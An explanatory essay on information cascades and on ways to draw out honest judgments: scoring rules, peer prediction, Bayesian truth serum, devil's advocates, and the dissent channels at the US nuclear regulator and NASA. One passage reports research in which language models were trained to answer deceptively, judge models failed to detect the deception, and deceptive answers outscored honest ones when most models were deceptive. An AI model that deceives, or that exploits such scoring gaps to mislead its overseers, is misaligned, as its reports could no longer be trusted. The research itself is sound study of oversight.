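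In the running example, a selfish third person copies the first two if both followed their own signals and approved. A planner would ask her to follow her own signal instead if each person's success counted for more than about 80% as much as the success of the person before. However much the planner cares about the future, there comes a point when the planner lets people copy, because a majority can become so large that further evidence is not worth the mistakes needed to get it. The more the planner cares about the future, the larger that majority must be, and the less likely the group is to settle on the wrong answer. A committee that makes a single decision at the end has no reason to stop asking members to follow their own signals, since their individual mistakes do no harm in themselves.

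Smith and colleagues also show that, for many common kinds of evidence, people should lean more strongly against an option the more likely it seems to be right. Choosing the unpopular option is then more surprising, so others learn more from it. This result does not apply to simple signals that are either favourable or unfavourable. With those, people should follow their own signals for longer than they would choose to.

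To get selfish people to behave this way, Smith and colleagues propose paying a person more if the next person makes the same choice. They compare this to universities rewarding authors whose work others cite. The next person has evidence of her own, so her agreement suggests that the first was right, and the organiser can pay the reward without knowing the truth. This works only while she would still act on her own evidence, because once a cascade has begun she would agree with any popular choice.

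### Few experimental tests

There is very little experimental evidence on minority rewards. Mann presents his rule as a theoretical result that still needs testing.

The closest experiment, which predates his rule, is in *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities*. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) ran it online with more than 6,000 people, usually in groups of 20. Participants took turns choosing between two investments, A and B, only one of which would succeed. A had a 55% chance of succeeding, and each participant received a private tip that was correct 60% of the time. Choosing the right investment earned 10 "Lotto-Euros". In one version, called "Early bird", participants paid 0.4 Lotto-Euros for each earlier person who had made the same choice.

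In theory, this fee should interrupt cascades. If the first person chooses A, the next two should copy her whatever their tips, since A is still at least 55% likely to succeed. The fourth would pay 1.2 to join them, more than the 1.0 she could expect to gain by ignoring a tip for B. So she should follow her own tip, and her choice becomes informative again. Unlike a minority reward, however, the fee applies whether or not people are right.

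Another version gave participants 0.4 for each later person who made the same choice, which resembles Smith and colleagues' proposal. Drehmann and colleagues found that participants seemed to consider only the people before them, not how those after them might respond. This suggests that payments that depend on the next person's choice may not work well, although the amounts were small and did not follow Smith and colleagues' formula.

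People are more willing to stand out when it can win them a prize. In Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz's *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (2020), an outside evaluator looked at every group member's choices and picked one member. Some groups knew that the chosen member would gain money, and others knew that she would lose it. A possible reward made people more likely to move away from the others' choices, and a possible punishment made them more likely to conform. This was true for difficult factual questions, preferences between paintings and a creative task with colours. Strong anticonformity was rare even when there was a reward.

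The evaluator did not have to reward correct answers, so the experiment shows that rewards can produce dissent, but not that the dissent contains useful information.

### Contests and exaggeration

Some professions already reward people for being right when others were wrong. Mann gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for linking stomach ulcers to a bacterium. He contrasts science with political punditry, where few people make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, people gain by being different whether or not they have evidence.

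Even a contest that asks for precise predictions can encourage dishonesty if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose 100 forecasters all think a product has a 20% chance of failing. The prize goes to whoever's forecast is closest to the outcome, which counts as 100% if the product fails and 0% if it doesn't. Forecasters who tie share the prize. If they all say 20%, each gets one-hundredth of it. If one of them says 0% instead, she has an 80% chance of winning the whole prize. Even if she says 100%, she has a 20% chance, so on average she wins twenty times as much as she would by answering honestly.

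The contest reaches equilibrium when 80 forecasters say 0% and 20 say 100%, because everyone then has the same expected prize. The average forecast is still 20%, but no individual forecast is honest. An organisation that listened only to last year's winner would get a forecast of 0% or 100%, even though no forecaster is that certain.

Mann's rule avoids this by matching the size of the reward to the strength of the evidence. A prize for the single best forecast has no such limit, and the temptation to exaggerate grows with the number of contestants.

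Rewarding dissent may also lead people to stage it. Colleagues who expect to work together for years could take turns opposing the majority and share the rewards. Observers who suspected this would give every dissenting vote less weight, including the honest ones. Organisations that appoint a dissenter have a similar problem, because everyone knows she would object whatever she believed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

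Mann's rule, minority rewards and pay for a correct majority all require somebody to find out the right answer. For a safety decision, this can take about a decade, as it did with the Lap-Band, and by then the panel's members may have retired.

If the committee rejects a product, nobody may ever learn whether it was safe. Suppose five reviewers vote under Mann's rule, and the organiser can pay them only if the product goes on sale. The first four split evenly, and the last has an "unsafe" signal. If she says "unsafe", the committee rejects the product and she earns nothing. If she says "safe", the product goes on sale, and she has a 1/3 chance of earning 1/4 of a unit. The payment therefore encourages her to approve a product that she thinks is probably dangerous. If the organiser treated every rejection as correct, she would earn 1/4 for certain by saying "unsafe", so she would say it even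 if her signal was "safe".

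## How can honest judgments be rewarded when the truth comes late or never?

If the truth will eventually come out, an organisation can pay people for stating accurate probabilities. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives people the highest expected payment when they state the probability they believe. Under the quadratic rule, someone who gives an event a probability of q earns 1 − (1−q)² if it happens and 1 − q² if it does not.

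Suppose Grace, a reviewer, believes that a product has a 20% chance of failing within a year, and a perfect forecast earns $100.

| Her forecast | Pay if the product fails | Pay if it does not | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $80 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $83 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $84 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |

She does best by saying 20%. Any other forecast lowers her expected pay by $100 times the square of its distance from her true belief, so saying 50% costs her $100 × 0.3², or $9. The squaring matters because if she lost a dollar for every percentage point of error instead, she could expect $80 for saying 0% and only $68 for saying 20%.

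Paying for accurate probabilities also prevents cascades among people who speak in turn, since each stated probability reveals the speaker's signal. But the organiser can't pay anyone until the outcome is known.

### Scoring one reviewer against another

When there is no outcome to compare a report with, the organiser can compare it with another person's report. The obvious method is to pay reviewers for agreeing, but this can punish honesty. Take the product that everyone initially thinks is safe at 9 to 1, with signals that are right 2/3 of the time. Grace has an alarming signal, which lowers the odds to 9 to 2. Henry reviews the same product separately. He will have an alarming signal with probability 1/3 if the product is safe and 2/3 if it is unsafe, so Grace puts the chance that he is alarmed at:

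9/11 × 1/3 + 2/11 × 2/3 = 13/33, or about 39%

If the organiser pays her for matching Henry's report, she has a 39% chance of being paid when she reports the alarm and a 61% chance when she hides it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) compares this problem to an information cascade.

Their solution, peer prediction, pays Grace for how well her report predicts Henry's. The organiser turns her report into a forecast and scores it with a proper scoring rule. If she reports an alarm, the forecast is a 39.4% chance that Henry is alarmed too. If she reports a reassuring signal, the odds that the product is safe rise to 18 to 1, and the forecast is 18/19 × 1/3 + 1/19 × 2/3, or 35.1%. Under the quadratic rule, with $100 for a perfect forecast, her pay is:

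| Her report | Pay if Henry reports an alarm | Pay if he does not | Expected pay if her signal is alarming | Expected pay if it is reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | $63.27 | $84.48 | **$76.12** | $77.04 |
| Reassuring | $57.86 | $87.69 | $75.94 | **$77.22** |

Grace earns most by reporting whichever signal she has, as long as she expects Henry to be honest. The same is true for Henry, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy while the other stays honest. Grace doesn't have to calculate anything herself, but she has to trust the organiser's calculations.

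The method also works when people report in turn. The organiser updates the starting odds after each report and scores each person against the next. The last person has nobody to be scored against, so she has no reason to be honest. That removes the incentive for the person before her, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last three reports hidden until all three are in, then scoring them against one another in a ring. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a design in which the process stops at random after any report, and earlier forecasters earn more if their forecasts match the last one more closely.

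### Small payments and different starting beliefs

In the table, Grace earns less than 20 cents more for an honest alarm than for a false reassurance, because her signal changes her forecast of Henry's report by only four percentage points. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all the payments, which strengthens the incentive without making lies more attractive. But to make an honest alarm worth $100 more than a lie, he would have to multiply them by about 540. Grace would then gain about $2,900 for reporting the alarm if Henry was alarmed too, and lose about $1,700 if he was not. Averaging her scores against several reviewers would reduce the effect of luck but not increase the expected reward for honesty.

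The organiser also has to know what the reviewers believed at the start. If Grace's private starting odds that the product was safe were above about 15 to 1, then even after her own alarm she would expect Henry's chance of being alarmed to be closer to 35% than to 39%, and she would earn more by hiding her alarm. If her starting odds were below about 4 to 1, she would earn more by reporting an alarm she did not have. Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their starting beliefs as well, preferably before they see the evidence.

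When evidence varies in strength, a reviewer who can only report yes or no must also decide how worrying the evidence has to be before she reports an alarm. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, found that several well-known schemes then lose many of their honest equilibria. The payments may push reviewers towards a different threshold from the one the organiser wants.

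### Answers that are more common than people predicted

Bayesian truth serum, a method Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, does not require the organiser to know the starting beliefs. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The organiser pays for accurate predictions and gives a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. To calculate the bonus, the organiser divides the share of people who gave the answer by the average predicted share and takes the logarithm.

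Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own signals as evidence about other people's. Grace expects 39% of reviewers to be alarmed, and she knows that those with reassuring signals expect only 35%. She therefore expects alarms to be more common than reviewers predict on average. The theory assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, and it works best with a large group.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same idea to choose an answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. They illustrate it with two yes-or-no questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people say yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. In a simplified model of the two questions, the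 votes and the voters' confidence are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

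No method that uses only votes and confidence can answer both questions correctly. The predictions distinguish the two questions because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others will get it wrong.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

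The surprisingly popular rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people usually predicted that others would split almost evenly. The art experiment most resembles a safety review in which everyone expects the product to be safe. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each tended to guess low, and a majority vote counted this shared expectation once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

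A small safety panel should still not rely on this rule. Suppose reviewers report their signals for the 9-to-1 product and predict what share of the others will be alarmed. The average prediction will be between 35% and 39%. In a very large panel, close to 67% of reviewers would be alarmed by an unsafe product and 33% by a safe one, so the rule would nearly always be right. In a panel of seven, three alarms exceed the prediction, even though the odds are then 18 to 1 that the product is safe. The rule would reject 43% of safe products with seven reviewers and about a quarter of them with a hundred. A chair who knows the starting odds and the accuracy of the signals should use them to calculate the odds directly from the reported signals.

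The rule also fails if she asks only for verdicts, because a unanimous "safe" that everyone predicted would not be surprising.

### When everyone gives the same empty report

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium in these schemes. Suppose Grace and Henry both report "reassuring" every time without looking at the product. Under the payments in the table above, each earns $87.69, while two honest reviewers earn $76.82 on average. Neither can gain by being honest alone, because reporting an alarm would lower that person's pay to $84.48. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in peer prediction.

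People do find these equilibria. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction in 2014, using a repeated game. The peer-prediction payments made participants less honest, because they learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing, whereas most participants were honest without the payments.

Miller and colleagues suggest several defences against collusion. The organiser can wait until the reports are in, then choose at random whom to compare each reviewer with. He can also make each reviewer fund another's payment, so that the group cannot raise its total pay by colluding. This removes the bonus for empty reports, but reviewers who submit them still avoid the work of examining the product.

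Some participants may also fail to see that honesty is in their interest. Researchers have proposed more than 25 mechanisms for encouraging honest answers, but the experimental evidence for them is limited and generally weak, partly because the mechanisms are hard to explain. Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people learned, through training and feedback, that honesty was in their interest under a proper scoring rule, but a panel that meets once would not get that practice.

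### Comparing reviewers on several products

Multi-task mechanisms make empty reports worthless by comparing two people's answers to several similar questions. One of them, determinant mutual information, works as follows when Grace and Henry review the same set of products:

1. The organiser divides the products into two groups.
2. In each group, he multiplies the number of products that both reviewers flagged by the number that both passed.
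3. He subtracts the number that only Grace flagged multiplied by the number that only Henry flagged.
4. He multiplies the results for the two groups to get the payment.

Suppose that in one group, both flagged one product, both passed two, Grace alone flagged one, and Henry alone flagged none. The result for that group is 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 2. If Grace passes everything without looking, the result is always zero because she has flagged nothing. As long as each of them uses the same strategy for every product, Grace cannot gain on average by misreporting her signals, whatever Henry's strategy is.

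Aznag, Bowers and colleagues proved in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) that no mechanism of this general kind can work when the number of shared questions is fixed at three or fewer. With four or five yes-or-no questions, the only mechanism that works is determinant mutual information, including versions of it that multiply all payments by a constant. If the number of questions can vary at random, another mechanism needs fewer than three on average.

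The payments are still a weak incentive when problems are rare. If four products each have 9 to 1 odds of being safe, signals are right two-thirds of the time and the maximum payment is $100, two honest reviewers can expect four cents each. More products help, but an organisation facing a single unusual decision may have no comparable products.

Asking for rankings avoids the bias towards "safe". Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that paying people simply for agreeing can work if they rank items and have no reason beforehand to expect one item to come above another. Suppose Grace has an alarming signal about one product and a reassuring signal about another. If Henry's signals about the two also differ, there is a 55% chance that he will rank them in the same order as Grace. The result applies even to people who dislike risk, because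 ranking honestly improves their chance of reaching any given level of pay. However, a ranking doesn't show whether even the safest product is safe enough to approve.

### Checking some of the answers

Reviewers can defeat a multi-task mechanism by coordinating on something irrelevant. If Grace and Henry both flag every product whose name begins with a letter from A to M, their reports will match perfectly even if neither has tested anything. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that occasional checks by a trusted evaluator are a better solution. The organiser pays reviewers according to how well they did on the checked items and a flat amount for the rest. They show that this gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms and requires fewer trusted evaluations.

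In the 9-to-1 example, such checks can be very effective if the organiser uses a proper scoring rule. If he simply paid Grace for matching the evaluator's verdict, she would still hide her alarm. Under the quadratic rule, reporting an alarm counts as forecasting an 82% chance that the product is safe, and reporting no alarm counts as forecasting 95%. If the evaluator always finds the truth, hiding an alarm costs her $1.67 of every $100 at stake, nine times as much as in peer prediction. Checking one product in nine therefore gives her the same incentive as comparing her with Henry on every product, and it also makes honesty her best choice whatever Henry does.

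Checks are of little use when nobody can discover the truth early, as with the Lap-Band's complications after ten years. The organiser could still use them to test whether reviewers read the evidence carefully, for example by including old cases whose outcomes the organiser knows but the reviewers don't.

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, address the related problem of committee members who don't know which option they would prefer if they studied the question. Members bet on the margin of a vote before taking part in it. The organiser rewards only accurate bets, which gives members a reason to study the options. In theory, even in a bad equilibrium, a large committee does at least as well as someone who chose using only what was known at the start. But the organiser may have to offer very large rewards.

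### Peer prediction for language models

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, which is risky if the judge is weaker than the model it assesses. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) instead tried peer prediction, which scores answers without anyone having to supply the correct one. A small "expert" model estimates how likely model A's answer is, first without seeing model B's answer and then after seeing it. Model B scores well if its answer makes model A's easier to predict.

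Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a measure of size) to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the model's lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the other model's answer because it cannot work out the answer itself, so a deceptive answer misleads it more.

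The method has limits that resemble those of peer prediction among people. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the models were deceptive, although a smaller expert performed better. Average scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). The models in these experiments were much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

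Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used determinant mutual information to score several models that judged another model's answers. The judges adjusted their behaviour to raise their scores, and their majority verdict guided the model that wrote the answers. Accuracy on standard tests was more than 10% higher than with existing methods, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion.

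Different models may still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. Peer prediction cannot separate these shared mistakes from shared correct answers, because in both cases one model's answers help predict another's.

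## Do devil's advocates and dissent channels bring out what people think?

Few organisations use the rules in the previous section to pay people for honesty. Those that worry about false agreement more often appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the favoured option whatever she believes. Some also run a dissent channel, a formal way for people who really disagree to put their objections on record.

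A real dissenter's objection reveals her private signal. In the running example, it halves the odds that the proposal is good. The same objection from a devil's advocate leaves the odds unchanged, because everyone knows she would have objected whatever her signal was.

A devil's advocate can still turn up new evidence. Suppose a product has an 80% chance of being safe, and a critic spends a week looking for a serious flaw. She would report a flaw in 60% of unsafe products and, mistakenly, in 10% of safe ones. If she reports one, the chance that the product is safe falls to 40%. If she doesn't, it rises to 90%. The chair learns something either way, provided the critic is free to report that she found nothing. If her role requires an objection every time, she may present a trivial flaw as a serious one.

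### Assigned critics and real dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues ran experiments comparing devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. In one, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, each participant read a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, two of these others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some sessions a third, person B, argued for a high amount, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

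*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. A real dissenter produced better results than any of three kinds of devil's advocate: one who privately agreed with the assigned position, one who privately disagreed, and one whose opinion nobody knew. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people cannot properly argue with someone who is only pretending.

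A group can produce more thoughts and better ideas without making more accurate decisions. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied how 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, sought information when making a decision. Groups whose members all preferred the same option tended to ask for information that supported it. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In a later experiment, Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring problem with the evidence divided among members, as in Stasser and Titus's work. Groups that started out in disagreement found the best candidate more often than groups that started out agreeing on a wrong one. This was true even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate, so a dissenter can help a group without being right.

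Reviews of devil's advocacy are more favourable. Charles Schwenk reviewed the research in 1990 and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, say the same of dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposed plans. But these studies compared the techniques with unchallenged expert advice. Together, the results suggest that an assigned critic is better than none and a real dissenter is better still. A chair who has collected private judgments already knows who disagrees and can ask that person to speak instead of appointing a critic.

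A devil's advocate might also make it easier for others to speak up. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants with one ally gave the majority's wrong answer only about a quarter as often as those who faced a unanimous group. But Asch's participants thought their ally was sincere, and someone who is obviously playing a role may help less. An ally also doesn't help people whom a cascade has persuaded, only those who are hiding their doubts.

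### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, everyone plays the critic. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Members write down reasons for the failure on their own and then read them out in turn, as in the nominal group technique. Because everyone has to find faults, nobody looks disloyal for naming one, but naming one doesn't show that a person expects the plan to fail. A leader who wants to know what members expect should also ask each of them privately for the probability that the plan will fail.

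The evidence for pre-mortems is thin. Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But the study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. People gave more reasons when told the outcome was certain, and it made little difference whether the outcome was set in the past or the future.

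In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but if a pre-mortem does so for good and bad plans alike, it doesn't help them tell which plans are good.

### How the US nuclear regulator records dissent

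The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has two formal routes for staff who disagree. The non-concurrence process is for documents still in draft. A differing professional opinion challenges a position that the agency has already adopted. The directive on differing professional opinions from the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The employee describes the position she disputes, her own view, and what might happen if the agency does not adopt it. She can suggest members for the review panel.
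2. A programme manager checks that the issue qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
3. A panel of agency experts who are independent of the issue reviews the objection.
4. A senior manager decides, and must give the employee reasons.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The directive allowed 135 business days (about six months) for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. An employee can file through a manager who keeps her name confidential, but she cannot file anonymously. Managers must not count a filing against her in a performance appraisal. She still has to do her assigned work under the final decision, even if she disagrees with it.

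A non-concurrence can add evidence before the agency decides, while a differing professional opinion can only reopen the question afterward. Even a late objection may break a cascade, since one piece of public evidence can be enough.

The commissioners themselves, at most five, vote in writing. Under the rules in NRC's *Voting* (2016), each completes a vote sheet with space for views and proposed changes, usually within ten business days. A computer system e-mails each vote to the other commissioners' offices as soon as a commissioner's staff register it, so commissioners who vote late can read their colleagues' votes first. The written views reduce the harm of voting in sequence, because a late voter can judge the reasoning behind the earlier votes. The votes would be independent if the secretary held them until all had arrived. The agency normally publishes the individual votes after the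 decision.

### Who uses the channels

NRC staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency had about 2,800 employees in 2020, which makes at most about one filing a year for every 280 people. Its executive director for operations, Mike King, says the vast majority of its decisions never need the process. Informal discussion may settle most disagreements, but low use could also mean people are afraid to file.

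An internal study of reprisals, which the agency released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), contains evidence of both progress and fear:

| Share of NRC staff who believed that | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It was safe to speak up | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People could speak the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
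| Management actively tried to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

In 2015, about 62% of staff said they were willing to use the formal processes and 15% said they were not. Of those who were not, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, or about one in eight of all staff. About a third of staff thought using the processes harmed a person's career.

The extent of retaliation is harder to establish. A 2010 audit by the agency's inspector general found several cases in which an employee's performance rating fell right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing caused the drop. The 2018 study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, and warned that employees may not report reprisals. Many people who had filed dissents said they had suffered for it, but the agency blacked out the exact figures to protect their identities.

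The study concluded that the data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists read the same study as proof of a "chilled work environment" in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The surveys support a narrower conclusion, that fear was common enough for managers to be wary of treating silence as agreement. Managers may also underestimate the problem. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), which 2,132 employees completed, senior and middle managers rated the dissent processes far more favourably than non-supervisory staff did.

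When people are afraid to object, their silence is less informative. Suppose five engineers each have an independent signal about whether a product is safe, each signal is right 2/3 of the time, and anyone with an alarming signal can file an objection. If everyone with an alarming signal would file, silence from all five multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 32. If only 62% of them would, it multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and if only 30% would, by 1.8. A manager who wrongly assumes that everyone would have spoken up will be far too confident that the product is safe.

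People need more than protection from retaliation. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. Roughly equal numbers blamed fear of punishment and a feeling that speaking up would make no difference. The duty to answer with reasons partly addresses this feeling, because the employee at least learns that somebody considered her evidence. The NRC's managers must also consider recognising people whose dissent proves valuable, which is a mild version of paying for accurate dissent. Whistleblower laws, including newer ones for AI companies, cover people who take a concern outside the organisation.

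### Two shuttle launches

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts, because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The investigators criticised a culture in which engineers struggled to get their concerns heard. NASA then made its engineering and safety officials more independent of programme managers. Under its later rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or take a formal dissent to higher management.

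In June 2006 NASA held a two-day flight readiness review to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was fit to launch on mission STS-121. The safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go" because they feared that foam would break off the ice-frost ramps, pieces of insulation on the fuel tank. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion group from three NASA centres had also called the risk "probable" and unacceptable. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, disagreed that the foam posed a "probable/catastrophic" threat and approved the launch.

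NASA overruled its safety chief, O'Connor, but his dissent was limited. He and Scolese wanted to redesign the ramps first because they feared losing the shuttle, but they said in a joint statement (NASA, 2006) that they believed the crew could return safely. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they also wrote on the flight certificate that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, since the crew of a damaged shuttle could take refuge in the space station. O'Connor said he had voted no partly to make sure that the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

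The dissent therefore changed who made the decision, and Griffin learned much more from the written reasons than he would have from two "no" votes. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but this is weak evidence that he was right. If the chance of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 20, it would still have returned 95% of the time, compared with 99% if the chance had been 1 in 100.

Objections delayed Discovery's mission STS-119, which NASA had planned to launch on 12 February 2009. On another shuttle's flight the previous November, a fragment had broken off a valve that controls the flow of hydrogen gas to the fuel tank. Engineers did not know how likely this was to happen again, or whether a fragment could rupture a pipe. A review on 20 February lasted nearly 14 hours and ended without approval. Engineers then ran more tests and found a better way to detect small cracks in the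 valves. NASA approved the flight on 6 March and launched it on 15 March.

A few weeks of tests could largely settle the engineers' doubts in 2009, but redesigning the ramps in 2006 would have taken much longer. Griffin worried that a long delay would put later flights under pressure. Nobody knows whether the 2009 delay prevented an accident.

### When the answer is always no

A dissent channel can follow its procedures and still never change a decision. Michael Peck, a former senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on recently studied faults. A panel reviewed his case, a manager rejected it and gave reasons, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. The panel may have been right, so one rejection does not show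 that the process is a formality. But if managers rejected every objection, however strong the evidence, their answers would be as uninformative as the choices of people in a cascade. An organisation can check for this by counting how often dissent leads to a different decision, a new condition or further tests.

Dissent is more likely to come too late to matter when the response to it is slow. At the NRC, non-concurrences had typically taken 59 business days and differing professional opinions 135. In March 2026 the agency set new targets of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average. Nuclear News reports that the agency now ranks issues by their importance to safety and gives the more important ones more resources. King said that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant".

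Ranking objections by importance makes sense if the agency can judge importance reliably at the start. But an employee may be objecting because she thinks her colleagues have underestimated a danger. If the people who rank her objection share her colleagues' view, they will give it little attention when they could learn the most from it. The risk would be lower if someone independent of the disputed decision did the ranking.

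Written dissents can also be useful to people outside the agency. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every dissent that staff had filed about its current overhaul of nuclear regulations, along with management's replies and the commissioners' vote sheets (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). When outsiders are expected to read these documents, managers have more reason to answer objections properly, but employees may be more reluctant to file them.

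## What changes when evidence is published and not only decisions?

A written dissent is useful to outsiders because it gives the reasons for a vote as well as the vote. An organisation can also publish the evidence behind all its decisions, such as test results and the arguments on each side. In the simple cascade model, this removes the cause of cascades, because others can use each person's signal even if that person went along with the majority.

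### How one disclosure can end a long cascade

In the running example, a thousand people may have approved the proposal based on only two signals, or on one signal and a coin toss. A single unfavourable test result, as reliable as one person's signal, is therefore enough to make choices informative again. Three such results would lower the odds that the proposal is good from 5:2 to 5:16. Everyone would then reject it regardless of their own signal, starting a new cascade.

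A disclosure that comes too early can do harm, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain. Suppose the public test is right 68% of the time, slightly more often than a private signal. The group's long-run accuracy depends on when the result appears:

| When the test result appears | Chance that later people are right |
|---|---|
| Never | 71% |
| Before the first person decides | 68% |
| After a cascade has begun | 79% |

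If the test result is published before anyone decides, it outweighs every private signal and everyone follows it. If it is published after a cascade has begun, it overturns 39% of wrong cascades and fewer than 5% of correct ones, but the first few people must decide without it. Publishing everyone's signals along with the test result would avoid the problem.

Real cascades may be harder to overturn, since they usually rest on more evidence than those in the model.

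### Results from the option that everyone chose

Publishing the results of past decisions can help expose bad choices, but people see results only for options that somebody has tried.

Cao and Hirshleifer (2002), in *Taking the Road Less Traveled*, give an example with two projects. Everyone knows that the familiar one always pays 1. The new one either always pays 2 or always pays 0. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it pays 2, and private signals about it are right 2/3 of the time. A favourable signal raises that chance to 57%, which is above the 50% needed to make the new project worth trying.

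If the first person has an unfavourable signal, she chooses the familiar project. If the second person has a favourable signal, it only cancels hers and brings the chance that the new project is better back to 40%, so he chooses the familiar project too, as does everyone after him. Each of them reports a payoff of 1, which adds nothing to what people knew. When the new project is better, this happens a third of the time. Publishing a single favourable signal about the new project could end the cascade, because the next person with a favourable signal would try it and show which project is better.

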